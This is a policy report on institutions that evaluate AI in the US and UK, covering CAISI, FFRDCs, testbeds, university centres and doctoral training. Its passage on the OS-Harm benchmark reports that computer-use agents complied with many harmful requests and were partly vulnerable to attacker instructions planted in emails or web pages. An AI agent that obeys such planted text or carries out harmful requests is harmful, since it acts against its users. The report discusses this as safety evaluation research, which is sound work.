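In April 2026 the administration hired a director for CAISI and dismissed him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head (Bennet 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). In October, Reuters relayed a report that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would answer to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director. In an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, two former officials said anonymously that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

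The centre also stopped publishing its reports on the safety of particular AI systems, and by August members of Congress were asking why. NIST still publishes guidance on methods, such as its November draft on uplift studies, so evaluators can keep learning from it. But the public hears much less about the models people use.

Some critics worry that the new arrangement could lead to altered or muted findings in deference to the technology industry, according to the Associated Press. So far there is evidence of closer control and less publication, but no document shows that anyone changed a result. The administration says CAISI needed to be closer to the people making decisions about AI because coordination with the Commerce Department had been poor. Others think the move could bring the centre more influence and perhaps more money. Being close to the president can help an institute if he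 wants to hear its findings, but it also makes it easier for his staff to block their publication.

AISI has faced less disruption than the American institute, although neither has its own statute. It kept its budget and main work when Labour replaced the Conservatives in July 2024. In February 2025 the new government renamed it the AI Security Institute and narrowed its focus to security and crime, leaving out bias and freedom of speech. Both countries dropped "safety" from their institute's name within a few months of each other, but only the American institute then lost two directors in one year.

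A law would make CAISI harder to abolish but would not have prevented most of these events. Under section 102, the commerce secretary would appoint the director, who would have no fixed term and no protection against dismissal. The director would report to Congress every year on the centre's budget, goals and staff shortages, and would take part in any White House process on AI policy. But the section would not require CAISI to publish its test results. Giving the director a fixed term and setting a deadline for publishing at least a summary of each evaluation would cost almost nothing, and would do more for the centre's independence than the extra $90 million a year.

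## Federally funded research and development centres

The US government pays outside organisations, such as universities, to run research centres staffed by specialists it cannot easily hire itself. Each of these federally funded research and development centres (FFRDCs) works mainly for one agency. They grew out of the Second World War, when the government needed physicists and engineers quickly. Los Alamos, which it set up to help develop the atomic bomb, is one of them. Gallo (2026), in *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)*, counts 41 centres, of which the Energy Department sponsors 16 and the Defense Department 10. In 2024 they did more than $31 billion of federally funded research, or 17% of all such research, up from 5% in 1953.

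Supporters of using this type of centre for AI evaluation say it could pay more than the civil service does, keep a team together for many years and stay independent of AI companies.

### The legal form

The Federal Acquisition Regulation, the rulebook for US government purchasing, defines federally funded research and development centres (FFRDCs) in *35.017 Federally Funded Research and Development Centers*. An FFRDC meets a special long-term need for research or development that its sponsor, the agency that funds and oversees it, could not meet as well with its own staff or ordinary contractors. A university, a non-profit or an industrial company can operate the centre but must run it as a separate unit.

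The centre gets unusual access to the government's staff, buildings and data, including confidential data from other suppliers. In return, it must have no organisational conflicts of interest, must disclose its affairs to the sponsor and must not use what it learns to compete with private firms.

*35.017-1 Sponsoring agreements* requires a written agreement between the sponsor and the centre that covers, among other things, the centre's purpose, what happens to its assets if the relationship ends, and whether it may work for anyone else. The agreement can last up to five years, and the sponsor can renew it after a review for up to five years at a time. The centre may not bid against other organisations for federal contracts, except contracts to run an FFRDC. This ban need not cover the parent organisation, so the rest of a university can still bid.

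Suppose the Air Force is considering an AI system that predicts engine failures, and the seller claims it catches 95% of them. A fair test needs the engine maker's failure records, which the engine maker would not want a possible competitor to see. An FFRDC can use them because it is not allowed to compete with the engine maker. The sponsor first confirms that the task fits the centre's purpose. The centre then builds a test from records the seller has never seen, runs the system and reports to the Air Force.

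The seller has no control over this test, but the Air Force has a lot of say in who sees the result. *FAR Overhaul*, a rewrite of the purchasing rules, says that agencies should share research results with other agencies and the private sector, subject to rules on security and data protection. Its rules on FFRDCs do not give the centres a right to publish.

### Other kinds of laboratory

The Defense Department also sponsors 15 university-affiliated research centres (UARCs), which resemble FFRDCs but must belong to a university and include education in their mission.

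| | Who runs it | How it gets federal work | Can it compete for other federal work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil-service laboratory, such as NIST | The government | Its agency assigns it | Not applicable |
| FFRDC | An outside operator | Its sponsor assigns it, without competition | No, except to run an FFRDC |
| UARC | A university | Mostly from its sponsor, without competition | Yes, more freely than an FFRDC |
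| Ordinary contractor | Its owners | Usually by winning contracts | Yes |

Many federal limits on pay and hiring do not apply to FFRDCs, because their staff work for the operator. A UARC has the same freedom and can also train students, so it might suit research on new test methods. An FFRDC is the safer choice when a test requires access to secrets from several rival suppliers.

Neither form is meant for routine work. According to the *Master Government List of Federally Funded R&D Centers*, kept by the National Science Foundation's statistics office (NCSES), the original 1967 criteria excluded organisations that mainly did routine quality control and testing. Those criteria would have ruled out a centre that ran the same benchmark on every new model, but not one that worked out what the benchmark should measure. The current rules omit this exclusion but still require a special research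 or development need.

### What existing centres do with AI

Carnegie Mellon University has run the Software Engineering Institute (SEI) for the Defense Department since 1985. SEI has roughly 700 staff and a budget of about $130 million a year, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda*. The university's *Renewed Mission* calls it the only FFRDC that focuses on software engineering, AI and cybersecurity.

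The Software Engineering Institute (SEI) helped to establish AI engineering, a set of practices for building AI systems that are reliable and work at large scale. It also runs an AI Security Incident Response Team, which analyses weaknesses in AI systems and responds to attacks on them. The SEI became a leader in this kind of security work after the Morris worm, a self-copying program that spread across the early internet in 1988.

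Evaluators test in advance whether a system could leak secret data, while incident response teams often start with a system that already has. Each can help the other. For example, records of real incidents show evaluators which failures their tests missed. But the Federation of American Scientists points out that the SEI's AI work concentrates on defence and is not a comprehensive evaluation of frontier models.

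NIST sponsors one FFRDC, the National Cybersecurity FFRDC, which the non-profit MITRE operates. It costs a few tens of millions of dollars a year and focuses on security, so it would be more likely to examine whether an attacker could break into an AI system than whether the system gives good medical advice.

The Energy Department's laboratories also have large AI programmes. Those at Los Alamos and Lawrence Berkeley mainly use AI for scientific discovery. But the weapons laboratories would be well suited to testing whether a model reveals nuclear secrets, because testers must know the secrets to recognise them in an answer. CAISI's unclassified tests could not easily cover this.

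These centres show that the government can assemble large technical teams outside the civil service. They are weaker evidence that this type of organisation produces good evaluations of general-purpose AI, because such evaluation has not been their main job.

### The proposed National AI Laboratory

The Federation of American Scientists wants the Commerce Department to sponsor a new FFRDC, the National AI Laboratory. Its argument starts from the administration's AI Action Plan, in which nearly two-fifths of the recommendations involve the department. The laboratory would have four main tasks:

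- to develop a science of measurement that predicts how models perform on real work;
- to turn this science into standards;
- to assess security problems, such as hidden back doors and prompts that get round a model's safeguards;
- to advise on which models or chips might need export controls.

Some of this work would take years, while other parts, such as testing a new foreign model, would take weeks. The Federation wants both kinds of work in one place, partly because good researchers are more likely to join if they can also work on fundamental questions. However, the laboratory would also support exports of American AI, so, like CAISI, it would be promoting an industry whose products it tested.

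The proposal comes in two sizes:

| | Small version | Full version |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Testbed for AI Competitiveness and Knowledge (TACK) | National AI Laboratory (NAIL) |
| Staff | Dozens | About 700, if it matched the SEI |
| Cost per year | A few tens of millions of dollars | About $130 million, if it matched the SEI |
| Purpose | To do some of the work and prove the idea | To do all of it and lead on international standards |

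The laboratory would mostly test models that others had already trained, so it would avoid the tens or hundreds of millions of dollars that training a large model can cost. The Federation still expects computing to cost millions of dollars a year.

The SEI's budget is about $186,000 per employee, including equipment and buildings. The Federation says that people with new doctorates often earn almost $400,000 at AI companies, twice the main federal pay limit. If the laboratory paid that much and overheads added a third, $130 million would cover about 240 people and no computing. It could match the SEI's size or the companies' pay, but not both. The small version could be a few dozen highly paid specialists, which may be a better use of the centres' freedom to set pay.

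### Does the government need a new centre?

Before creating an FFRDC, an agency must meet the conditions in *35.017-2 Establishing or changing an FFRDC*. The most important is that existing sources "cannot effectively meet" the need. The agency must also keep the centre's costs reasonable, provide reasonably continuous support and have enough expertise to judge its work. The centre's purpose must be clear enough to distinguish its work from that of other organisations.

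The Federation argues that no existing body meets the need, because the SEI works for the Defense Department, NIST's present FFRDC concentrates on security, and the work of companies and universities is not comprehensive. This shows that nobody now does the whole job, but the test under the rule is whether anybody could. The strongest alternative is a larger CAISI. The Federation replies that federal hiring rules would still slow CAISI down and limit what it could pay. That argument would be much weaker if Congress passed the Great American AI Act as drafted, which would relax CAISI's limits on hiring and pay.

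The Commerce Department could also pay the SEI to carry out an evaluation. The rules let an FFRDC work for another agency if its sponsor agrees, the task fits its mission and private firms cannot do it. Such a contract would be a cheap way to test whether an FFRDC is suited to evaluating frontier models before creating a new one. Adding AI evaluation to the mission of NIST's existing FFRDC might save less time, because an agency that changes a centre's basic purpose must meet the same conditions as one that creates a centre.

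The condition on expertise is harder to meet than the Federation suggests. The Federation expects CAISI to judge the laboratory's work, but the full version of the laboratory would have 13 times CAISI's present budget. The laboratory's higher salaries might also attract CAISI's best people, which would leave CAISI with fewer experts to check the work.

Setting up the laboratory would take time, typically 12 to 18 months by the Federation's estimate. The Department of Homeland Security announced in April 2008 that it intended to create an FFRDC for systems engineering, and in 2009 chose MITRE to run it. NIST awarded the contract for the cybersecurity centre on 24 September 2014, 17 months after publishing its first notice on 22 April 2013.

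Public notices account for only part of the delay. The Federation describes a requirement for at least three notices over 90 days. *FAR Overhaul* calls for only one, at least 90 days before the contract, and none if a law requires the centre. An act of Congress could therefore save about three months, but the department would still need to choose an operator, negotiate an agreement and find the money.

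The language benchmark SuperGLUE remained useful for about as long as it takes to set up one of these centres. If the department designed the laboratory around today's tests, many of them could be out of date by the time it opened. The founding agreement should instead specify the questions the laboratory must answer, such as how well a test score predicts failures in use.

### Shared testbeds

A testbed is a shared facility where researchers can test AI systems under known conditions. The *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026*, a bipartisan bill that four U.S. senators introduced in February, defines it as a facility for "rigorous, transparent, and replicable testing". A testbed can be physical, such as a room full of robots, or virtual, such as a power grid simulated on a supercomputer.

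Huang (2022), in *Creating an AI Testbed for Government*, proposed a testbed for AI that agencies buy to provide public services. In May 2025, five senators introduced a bill for a pilot testbed run by NIST and the Energy Department, as MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Senate Bill Looks to Improve AI Testing* reports. Section 401 of the Great American AI Act repeats most of the Senate's February text on testbeds.

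The Office of Rep. Trahan's *The Great American AI Act Discussion Draft* (2026) gives the Energy Department and NIST a year to set up the programme. It would bring together national laboratories, companies, universities and the National AI Research Resource, a pilot scheme that gives researchers and students access to computing power and data. Roll Call reports that the House science committee voted 29–0 in June for a separate bill that would put that scheme into law.

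The programme would give priority to security risks, including cyberattacks by AI systems and chemical, biological and nuclear threats, and could use classified testbeds at the national laboratories. It would also have to develop tests that need high, medium and low amounts of computing power, where practicable. A laboratory might run a full cyber test on a supercomputer, while a university checked the main finding with a smaller test. This would help evaluators who have good methods but little equipment, such as those in the African projects that Adan and colleagues studied.

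Developers could submit their models voluntarily. Only the developer and the programme's staff would see information that the developer called confidential, though the programme could publish combined results with the names removed. This protects trade secrets, but a hospital could not use the combined results to choose between two products.

Section 402 would require NIST to reimburse a national laboratory, under a written agreement, for the use of its computers or experts. If a month of tests cost $2 million, that would be a fifth of CAISI's maximum budget for 2026. Sections 401 to 403 authorise no money for the programme, so NIST would have to pay from another budget.

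The commerce secretary, who oversees NIST, could waive NIST's payment to the laboratory if doing so helped the Commerce Department's work. But the draft states that it doesn't authorize the secretary to use the Energy Department's money, and it doesn't specify who would cover the laboratory's costs after a waiver. A laboratory that expected to go unpaid would have good reason to put its own projects first. A dedicated budget for laboratory time would avoid this problem.

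The draft's measures of success also need work. The departments would have to assess how well the programme encouraged partnerships and how much it increased the use of AI. A testbed could do well on both even if its tests had no predictive value. NIST's progress report and the start of the programme are both due within a year of the law's passage, so the report might have little progress to describe.

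The programme would last seven years, and CAISI's legal basis under the same draft would last three. In July 2026, House members introduced a separate bill based on the draft's proposals for audits and transparency, according to *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026).

### Continuity and weak competition

MITRE (2025) says FFRDCs arose from a desire for research "independent of the ups and downs of the marketplace" and free of civil-service restrictions. MITRE operates several of these centres, so it has an interest in praising them, but the centres' record supports the claim about stability. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory has worked under the same contract since 1964, and Carnegie Mellon has run the Software Engineering Institute for four decades.

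AI evaluators could benefit from this, because to find out whether a test predicts failures, somebody has to keep the results and look for those failures years later.

The same stability can protect a centre that has stopped doing good work. Federal law exempts FFRDCs from the usual rules on competition, and renewals often happen without a rival bid. Carnegie Mellon University won the SEI contract in 2015, with an option to extend it, and received an extension worth up to $2.7 billion in 2020. ExecutiveGov's *Carnegie Mellon University Books $1.5B Contract for DOD R&D* reports that the Air Force renewed the contract in 2025 for up to $1.5 billion without offering it to any other operator.

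These figures are ceilings and are a poor guide to what the SEI will receive. The Air Force committed only $416,000 when it signed the 2025 contract. The length of the renewal is also unclear. Carnegie Mellon describes it as five years, while Collins's Air Force article, *Strategic Services' branch receives contracting unit award for 2025*, gives it as ten. Another five-year option, like the one in 2015, could explain the difference.

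Gallo reports several complaints about the lack of competition. In 1997 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, said this was unjustified for much of the centres' work. The Professional Services Council argues that private firms are now at least as good at systems engineering, though it represents firms that want the contracts. The Defense Business Board, another advisory body, agreed in 2016 that companies could provide most of the technical services. But it saw good reasons to keep using FFRDCs in many cases, such as when the work raises conflicts of interest or requires access to competitors' confidential information.

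The better reason to create a new FFRDC for AI evaluation is that some tests need classified information or the secrets of several competing companies. Expertise alone does not justify one, because companies and non-profits already know how to test models.

Before each renewal, a sponsor must conduct a review that includes the centre's effectiveness, its costs and the alternatives to it. These reviews depend on good information about the centres. In 2022 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that the Pentagon office responsible for FFRDC policy did not receive yearly information on the centres' performance. In 2024 it found that the Department of Homeland Security relied on incomplete surveys of the people who used its centres.

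### Mission creep and micromanagement

A centre with skilled staff and a secure contract can easily take on work outside its original purpose. Congress has tried to prevent this at the Defense Department through yearly spending laws, which since 1993 have barred the department from creating new FFRDCs. The laws also limit how many years of staff time the department can use at existing ones.

The limit forces the department to choose its most important projects, but officials told GAO in 2018 that demand far exceeded supply, so some work had to wait until later years. A safety test of an AI model would probably be of little use after such a delay, because the developer may have replaced the model by then. The limit does not cover work for other agencies, so it would not stop the SEI from testing a model for the Commerce Department.

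The National AI Laboratory would start with a broad mission, ranging from measurement science to export controls and training federal staff, so its sponsor would find it hard to say which new tasks fell outside that mission. A laboratory limited to test methods and security evaluations would be easier to judge.

Sponsors can also control a centre too closely. In 2013 three think tanks with different political outlooks complained that hundreds of officials were checking decisions that researchers and managers at the Energy Department's laboratories should have made themselves. The department had reasons to watch its laboratories carefully. At Los Alamos, two computer hard drives went missing in 2000, and in 2004 the mishandling of classified data and a laser accident that partly blinded a student led to a seven-month closure, which cost $370 million.

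The Federation of American Scientists cites experts who think the best sponsors set "the what" and let the laboratory decide "the how". This is especially important in evaluation, because a sponsor that chooses the questions, the scoring rule and the pass mark can influence the result without asking anyone to change it.

### Distance from industry and dependence on the sponsor

An FFRDC has some protection from the influence of the companies it tests, because it must avoid conflicts of interest and gets most of its money from the government. In 2019 the US Government Accountability Office found that all five of the Defense Department's study and analysis centres had conflict-of-interest policies that met the rules, though this is more evidence about the policies than about how staff behaved.

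The protection depends partly on who runs the centre. The Federation suggests that a non-profit devoted to AI measurement could run the National AI Laboratory. Such a non-profit might rely on developers for model access in its other work, so the Commerce Department would need to ask about all of its work before choosing it.

The regulation gives FFRDCs special access to data held by the government and its suppliers. This would help a centre test a system that an agency was buying, but it does not include a right to examine a developer's unreleased model. The National AI Laboratory would need the company's consent for that, as CAISI does.

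The laboratory would also depend on the Commerce Department. The operator would employ the director, so a commerce secretary could not simply dismiss a director within days, as happened at CAISI. But the secretary could send the laboratory less work or decline to renew its agreement. Under *FAR Overhaul*, a centre whose sponsor no longer needs it must move to another agency or close.

The rules allow several agencies to sponsor one centre. The Treasury, the Department of Veterans Affairs and the Social Security Administration already share one. If Commerce, Energy and Homeland Security jointly sponsored the AI laboratory, it would be more likely to survive a dispute with any one of them. The sponsoring agreement could also give the laboratory the right to publish its methods and main conclusions after a short security review. Without such a clause, the laboratory could be unable to publish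 its findings even if it were independent of every AI company.

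## University research centres

Carnegie Mellon University, which runs the Software Engineering Institute for the Defense Department, also has a much smaller AI evaluation centre that it shares with NIST. Professors and students do most of the work at university centres like this one, and they usually publish it. These centres are therefore better suited to research on test methods than to testing a model that a company is about to release.

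### How a cooperative research centre works

US federal law gives an agency three main ways to pay an outside organisation. Under a contract, the agency buys something for its own use. A grant supports work with a public purpose, with little involvement from the agency. A cooperative agreement supports the same kind of work, but the agency expects to be substantially involved, for example by having its own scientists join the research. The term "cooperative research centre" describes how people work together and does not determine the legal form of the award. Carnegie Mellon University describes its centre with NIST as joint but calls NIST's award a grant.

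In September 2024, NIST awarded the university $6 million to set up the AI Measurement Science & Engineering Cooperative Research Center (AIMSEC). The money came from a NIST programme that supports research matching the agency's objectives and also tries to increase the number of scientists who can do measurement research. If a doctoral student costs $100,000 a year with tuition and overheads, the whole $6 million would support 12 students for five years.

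NIST's priorities set the broad aims, which include finding better ways to measure validity, privacy and security, and to evaluate generative AI at any stage of development or use. Faculty lead the projects within those aims, and students and junior researchers typically do much of the daily work. AIMSEC's *Measuring & Managing AI Risk* adds that NIST's scientists and partners from government and industry should take part. Those partners matter because they have real problems in fields such as finance, education and human services on which new methods can be tried.

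Researchers who write a paper with federal grant money can normally keep the copyright, while the government gets a free licence to use the work. Under a 1985 presidential directive, the results of fundamental research at universities should stay unrestricted unless the government classifies them. Individual awards can add conditions, as can companies that lend confidential data. Even so, a professor in a cooperative centre starts with more freedom to publish than a researcher in an FFRDC.

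A university centre for AI measurement could lose its federal funding if its work no longer matches the administration's priorities. In April 2025 the Commerce Department, NIST's parent, gave that reason when it said it would end nearly $4 million of funding for climate research at Princeton.

### The four phases of an evaluation

AIMSEC's *Our Approach* divides an evaluation into four phases. Suppose a bank is considering an AI system that recommends whether to approve small loans.

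1. **System scoping.** The bank decides what the system is for, what data it needs and how staff will use it. A system that advises a loan officer needs different tests from one that decides alone.
2. **Comprehensive model testing.** Evaluators run the system on past applications, without letting it affect any customer, to see whether it deserves further testing.
3. **Red teaming.** Technical experts and experienced loan officers try to break it, perhaps with forged payslips or an applicant whose income is unusual but genuine.
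4. **System field testing.** A few branches try the system, and evaluators study its effects on staff and customers before the bank extends the trial.

The second phase relies on observational data, meaning records of what happened outside an experiment, and these have gaps. Suppose the bank has 1,000 old applications. It approved 700, and 630 of those borrowers repaid. It refused the other 300, so nobody knows whether they would have repaid. If the new system recommends lending to 200 of those 300, the old records cannot show whether it is right. The bank would have to lend to some similar applicants in the field test and see whether they repay.

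Using the second phase as a filter saves money, but it can reject good systems. Dropping every product with a poor early score, for example, might have eliminated the meal planner in NIST's ARIA pilot, which did much better with ordinary users than on the fixed prompts.

AIMSEC also calls for testing to "move to the left", engineers' slang for doing it earlier. The bank's developers would make the system easy for evaluators to inspect, and would produce evidence about its safety as they built it. When the developers changed the model, evaluators could update the evidence instead of starting again. But evaluators who help to design a system have a stake in its success, so somebody else should make the final judgement.

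### One study and its limits

AIMSEC's *Publications* includes *OS-Harm* (2025), a benchmark for AI agents that operate a computer much as a person would. Kuntz, Duzan and colleagues wrote 150 tasks covering three kinds of danger. In some tasks, the user asks for something harmful, such as help with disinformation. In others, the user's request is innocent, but an email or web page contains an attacker's instructions to the agent. In the rest, nobody intends harm, but the agent might cause it by mistake.

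Each agent worked in a simulated desktop with ordinary programs such as an email client, a browser and a code editor. A language model then judged whether the agent had completed the task and whether it had acted safely. The researchers compared its verdicts with human ones using the F1 score, which is 1 for perfect agreement and falls when the judge misses cases or flags cases that humans did not. If humans and the judge each marked 50 runs as unsafe, but only 40 runs were marked by both, the F1 score would be 0.8. The actual judge scored 0.76 on task completion and 0.79 on safety, so it was useful for comparing agents but not reliable enough to establish that any one agent was safe.

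The agents used models that were among the best at the time, including OpenAI's o4-mini and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. All of them complied with many openly harmful requests, were fairly vulnerable to planted instructions, and occasionally did something unsafe without any prompting. Much stronger models have since replaced them, so these results are a poor guide to today's agents, but evaluators can still reuse the tasks and the method of checking the judge.

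It is unclear how much of this work NIST's money paid for. Most of the researchers worked at EPFL, a Swiss university, and AIMSEC lists the paper because one co-author, Zico Kolter, is on its faculty. The list includes everything that affiliated professors choose to add, including a paper on workforce analytics. Counting its entries would therefore exaggerate what the $6 million achieved.

Kolter's position also raises a question about independence, because he helped to test a model from OpenAI and, as AIMSEC mentions, sits on the company's board. The conflict is fairly harmless here, since the results were not favourable to OpenAI and anybody can repeat the tests. It would be more serious in a study that kept its tasks secret or relied on confidential access to a model.

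Some of the centre's other work is closer to improving AI than to evaluating it. In August 2026, AIMSEC reported that a training framework had helped small models reach up to 86% of a large model's performance on clinical tasks. This could help rural hospitals that cannot afford the large model, but 86% was the best result, and hospitals would also need to know how poorly the small models can perform.

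In September 2026 the centre released MARS, an open-source environment for running AI evaluations. It overlaps in purpose with Inspect, the free software from Britain's AISI. Learning a second tool is worthwhile for evaluators mainly if it does something the first cannot, or if comparing the two exposes errors in either.

### Agent standards and cyber ranges

Two laboratories can test the same agent and get different scores because they disagree about what counts as success. If an agent books the right flight but deletes an unrelated calendar entry, one laboratory might pass it and the other fail it. A shared definition of success would make their results comparable, and a university is a natural place to negotiate one because it doesn't sell agents.

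Carnegie Mellon has helped to organise several meetings on AI evaluation. In October 2025 it joined the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and the University of California, Berkeley, to host a workshop for just over 40 experts. Brookings' *How can we best evaluate agentic AI* describes the workshop as the first in a series. According to Brookings' *Agentic AI evaluation*, the organisers want to agree on the basic questions, set a research agenda and build a network of people to pursue it.

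AIMSEC and Microsoft Research then planned a larger workshop for 22 and 23 October 2026, with 120 people from universities, companies, civil society and government. Its aim was to define shared standards and a measurement science for agents. Microsoft has engineers who know how agents fail in practice, but it also sells agents and would benefit from standards that its products already meet. The organisers could reduce this concern by publishing the participants' disagreements along with any agreed text.

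The same month, Eric Heim, Vyas Sekar and AIMSEC's research director, Ramayya Krishnan, proposed a national network of cyber ranges. A cyber range is a closed imitation of a computer network where people or AI agents can attack software without damaging real systems. Accredited sites around the country would follow shared rules, test software for organisations that could not afford to do so themselves, and pass confirmed flaws to existing reporting channels. One of these channels is VINCE, the Software Engineering Institute's platform where researchers and software makers can discuss a flaw before the public learns of it.

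For example, a small water company with no security team might want to know whether an AI agent could break into its control software. The nearest site would copy the software into its test range and let the agent attack it. If the agent found a way in, a second site would repeat the attack to confirm the result. The software's maker would then have time to write a fix, which would also protect every other water company that uses the software.

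The network would spread work that a single laboratory could not handle, but a leak from any one site could give attackers a list of unrepaired flaws. Accreditation would therefore have to cover security and staff as well as equipment, and the inspections would need funding. A trial with two or three sites could show whether they get the same results before the government pays for a national network.

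### New York's centre at Binghamton

New York State has started a much larger university centre, whose operating money is mostly private. In January 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul announced the Center for AI Responsibility and Research at Binghamton University, part of the State University of New York (SUNY). SUNY's *Governor Hochul Launches the Nation's First Independent AI Research Center* (2026) reports a $30 million gift from donors led by Tom Secunda, a Binghamton graduate who co-founded the financial data company Bloomberg, and $25 million from SUNY.

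Binghamton University's *Frequently Asked Questions about the Center for AI Responsibility and Research* says the gift covers leadership, researchers and their work, while the state's $25 million is for a building and equipment. It calls the state money "proposed" and says the university is still seeking funds for a permanent home. As a condition of the capital funding, Binghamton agreed to make its branding look more like SUNY's.

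By its formal launch on 10 November, the centre had become a statewide network. *New York launches AI safety research center at Binghamton University* (2026) reports that more than 80 scientists will take part while staying at their own institutions. The interim co-directors come from Columbia University and Cornell Tech, both private. The researchers will use Empire AI, a $500 million public-private computing project, so they are better placed than most academics to run large experiments on downloadable models.

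| | Carnegie Mellon's centre | Binghamton's centre |
|---|---|---|
| First announced | September 2024 | January 2026 |
| Main funding | $6 million from NIST | $30 million from donors, $25 million from the state |
| Researchers | Faculty and students, with NIST scientists | More than 80 scientists across the state |
| Main purpose | Better methods of evaluation | Safety research and tests of frontier models |
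| Position in late 2026 | Publishing papers and software | Recruiting, with interim leaders |

#### Will it test frontier models?

Spangler (2026), in *AI testing facility to be opened in NYS, Gov. Hochul says*, quotes the governor's office as promising "independent" testing of frontier systems at Binghamton University's centre, and the university includes the governor's statement among the centre's press releases. The university's FAQ, which seems to date from before the launch, lists four research areas: safety and security, transparency, repeatable science and the alignment of AI with human values. None of them mentions frontier models, so the plan to test them may have been added later.

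The centre can test any model on public sale, but it needs the developer's consent to test one before release. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will make large developers publish their safety frameworks, which describe how they manage serious risks, and report critical incidents within 72 hours. Testing before release will still need the developer's consent. Politico, as quoted in Slashdot's *New York Launches Nation's First State AI Testing Program* (2026), reports that the governor's office hopes the centre's researchers will examine the frameworks. That would be a good first project because the frameworks will be public, so no company could refuse access to them.

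#### Is it the first independent centre?

Hochul's January announcement called it the first independent AI research centre at any American public university. This is wrong if "independent" has its ordinary meaning. The University of California, Berkeley, has had the Center for Human-Compatible AI, which researches safe AI, since 2016. Within SUNY, UAlbany's AI & Society Research Center dates from 2025, and the student newspaper Pipe Dream reported an earlier state-funded Institute for AI and Society at Binghamton. The two SUNY centres have a broader social focus, but they are still AI research centres.

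Later versions of the claim are narrower. News 12's *New York launches first-in-the-nation AI research institute to test powerful systems* (2026) reports that Hochul calls it the first *statewide* AI research institute, and the headline Slashdot used refers to the first *state* testing programme. Both claims may well be true. Binghamton's own page, *AI Responsibility and Research*, more cautiously describes "one of the nation's first centers aimed at ethical AI research".

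The centre's independence matters more than whether it was first. Secunda's fortune comes from financial data, so the main gift does not depend on a frontier developer's goodwill, but SUNY did not name the other donors in its announcement. Secunda also chairs the board of Empire AI, and *Empire AI Newsletter, June 2026* (Keshav, 2026) lists the centre's interim co-director, Jeannette Wing, as a board member. The same few people therefore have influence over the centre's money, computers and leadership. Nothing suggests that they have misused it, but a published rule that donors cannot choose or review the tests would be a simple safeguard.

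The state has an interest in what the centre finds. At the launch, Hochul said that New York must hold AI developers accountable, and she plans to propose more AI laws. The centre should be free to publish evidence that a model is safer than expected, which might be unwelcome to a governor campaigning for stricter rules, and evidence that a model is dangerous, which might be unwelcome to one trying to attract AI companies.

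It is too early to judge the research. Binghamton University's *Fall Summit* describes an invitation-only meeting on 12 to 14 November where researchers and partners from government and industry were to prepare to work together. The centre was still setting its initial priorities ten months after the first announcement.

### Doctoral training centres in the UK

Britain funds some doctoral students in groups through centres for doctoral training. Each centre recruits a new cohort every year, teaches its members together and then supervises their separate projects. In an ordinary doctorate, a student joins one supervisor and learns mainly from that person's research team. In 2023, UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the government's main research funder, announced £117 million for 12 such centres in AI, or just under £10 million each on average.

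A centre at the University of York specialises in the safety of AI systems for as long as they are in use. It plans to train about 60 students in five yearly cohorts, drawn from law, philosophy and the social sciences as well as computer science. York has a long record in safety engineering, where a central tool is the safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, with evidence for each step. For a delivery robot, the argument might depend on the claim that it always stops for a child. A computer scientist could test that claim, and a lawyer could examine who would be responsible if it were false.

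King's College London and Imperial College London started a centre for safe and trusted AI in 2019. It concentrates on model-based AI, in which a system reasons from explicit descriptions of the world that people can inspect. Researchers can sometimes prove that such a system will never take a forbidden action, whereas tests of a language model can only show that it has not done so yet. Most of the systems evaluators now need to test are language models, so the centre's graduates may have to learn other methods at work, though their habits of precise reasoning will still be useful.

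York's first students began in 2024 with four years of funding, so most will finish in about 2028 and nobody yet knows where they will work. Even if a whole cohort of 12 joined AISI, it would add only about a tenth to the institute's 2025 technical staff. Some will probably join AI developers, since UKRI does not require them to work for the government afterwards. UKRI could learn a lot by publishing each graduate's type of employer one and five years after the doctorate.

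### Speed, secrecy and early access

Openness is the main advantage of university research. When a group publishes its tasks, code and results, critics can find mistakes, and a poorer laboratory can use the test without paying to develop its own. The group should still keep some tasks private, in case the published ones end up in training data.

Universities often work slowly. *OS-Harm* appeared about two months after OpenAI released o4-mini, which is fast for academic research but too late to influence the release. MARS came out two years after NIST's award. A doctorate takes about four years, so a student who builds a thesis around one model will probably graduate after people have stopped using it. A project on how to check an automatic judge, or on how well laboratory scores predict failures in hospitals, should still be useful by then.

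Sensitive tests, such as those involving unpatched software flaws or the steps for making a pathogen, are difficult to run securely on an open campus. Carnegie Mellon does much of its sensitive work in the Software Engineering Institute, a separate unit with its own rules. A university without such a unit would do better to leave these tests to a national laboratory or a government institute.

Lack of early access is the hardest weakness to fix, since a developer that hesitates to show an unreleased model to a handful of government testers is unlikely to show it to 80 professors at a dozen universities. A university could instead develop and publish a method, and CAISI or AISI could run it on the unreleased model. The university would not see the model, but it could later check whether the institute's result matched what happened after release.

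Early access is also unnecessary for much of what the public needs to know. Data & Society, a non-profit research institute, argued in *Our Statement on the White House's New Approach to AI Oversight* (2026) that oversight must cover the whole chain from development to use, not only laboratory testing of frontier models before release. It noted that CAISI itself calls monitoring after release a crucial practice. Universities are well placed for this work because many run hospitals and train teachers, and their researchers can follow a product for years after its developer has moved on to the next one.

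## Scholarships that require government service

Universities that teach AI evaluation cannot decide where their graduates work. A scholarship for service is meant to bring graduates into government by requiring them to repay the money if they do not work there long enough.

The main American scheme that covers AI is the CyberAICorps Scholarship for Service. The National Science Foundation (NSF), a federal agency that funds university research and teaching, started it in 2026. It extends CyberCorps, a cybersecurity scheme that enrolled its first 31 students in 2001. CyberCorps reliably led to government jobs until 2025, when hiring freezes left many scholars without the jobs they had promised to take.

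### From the award to the first job

NSF funds universities, which choose the students. A university with a strong programme in AI or cybersecurity can apply for up to $2.5 million over three years under NSF's call for proposals, *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity Education Innovation and Scholarship for Service*. Outside experts normally review each proposal.

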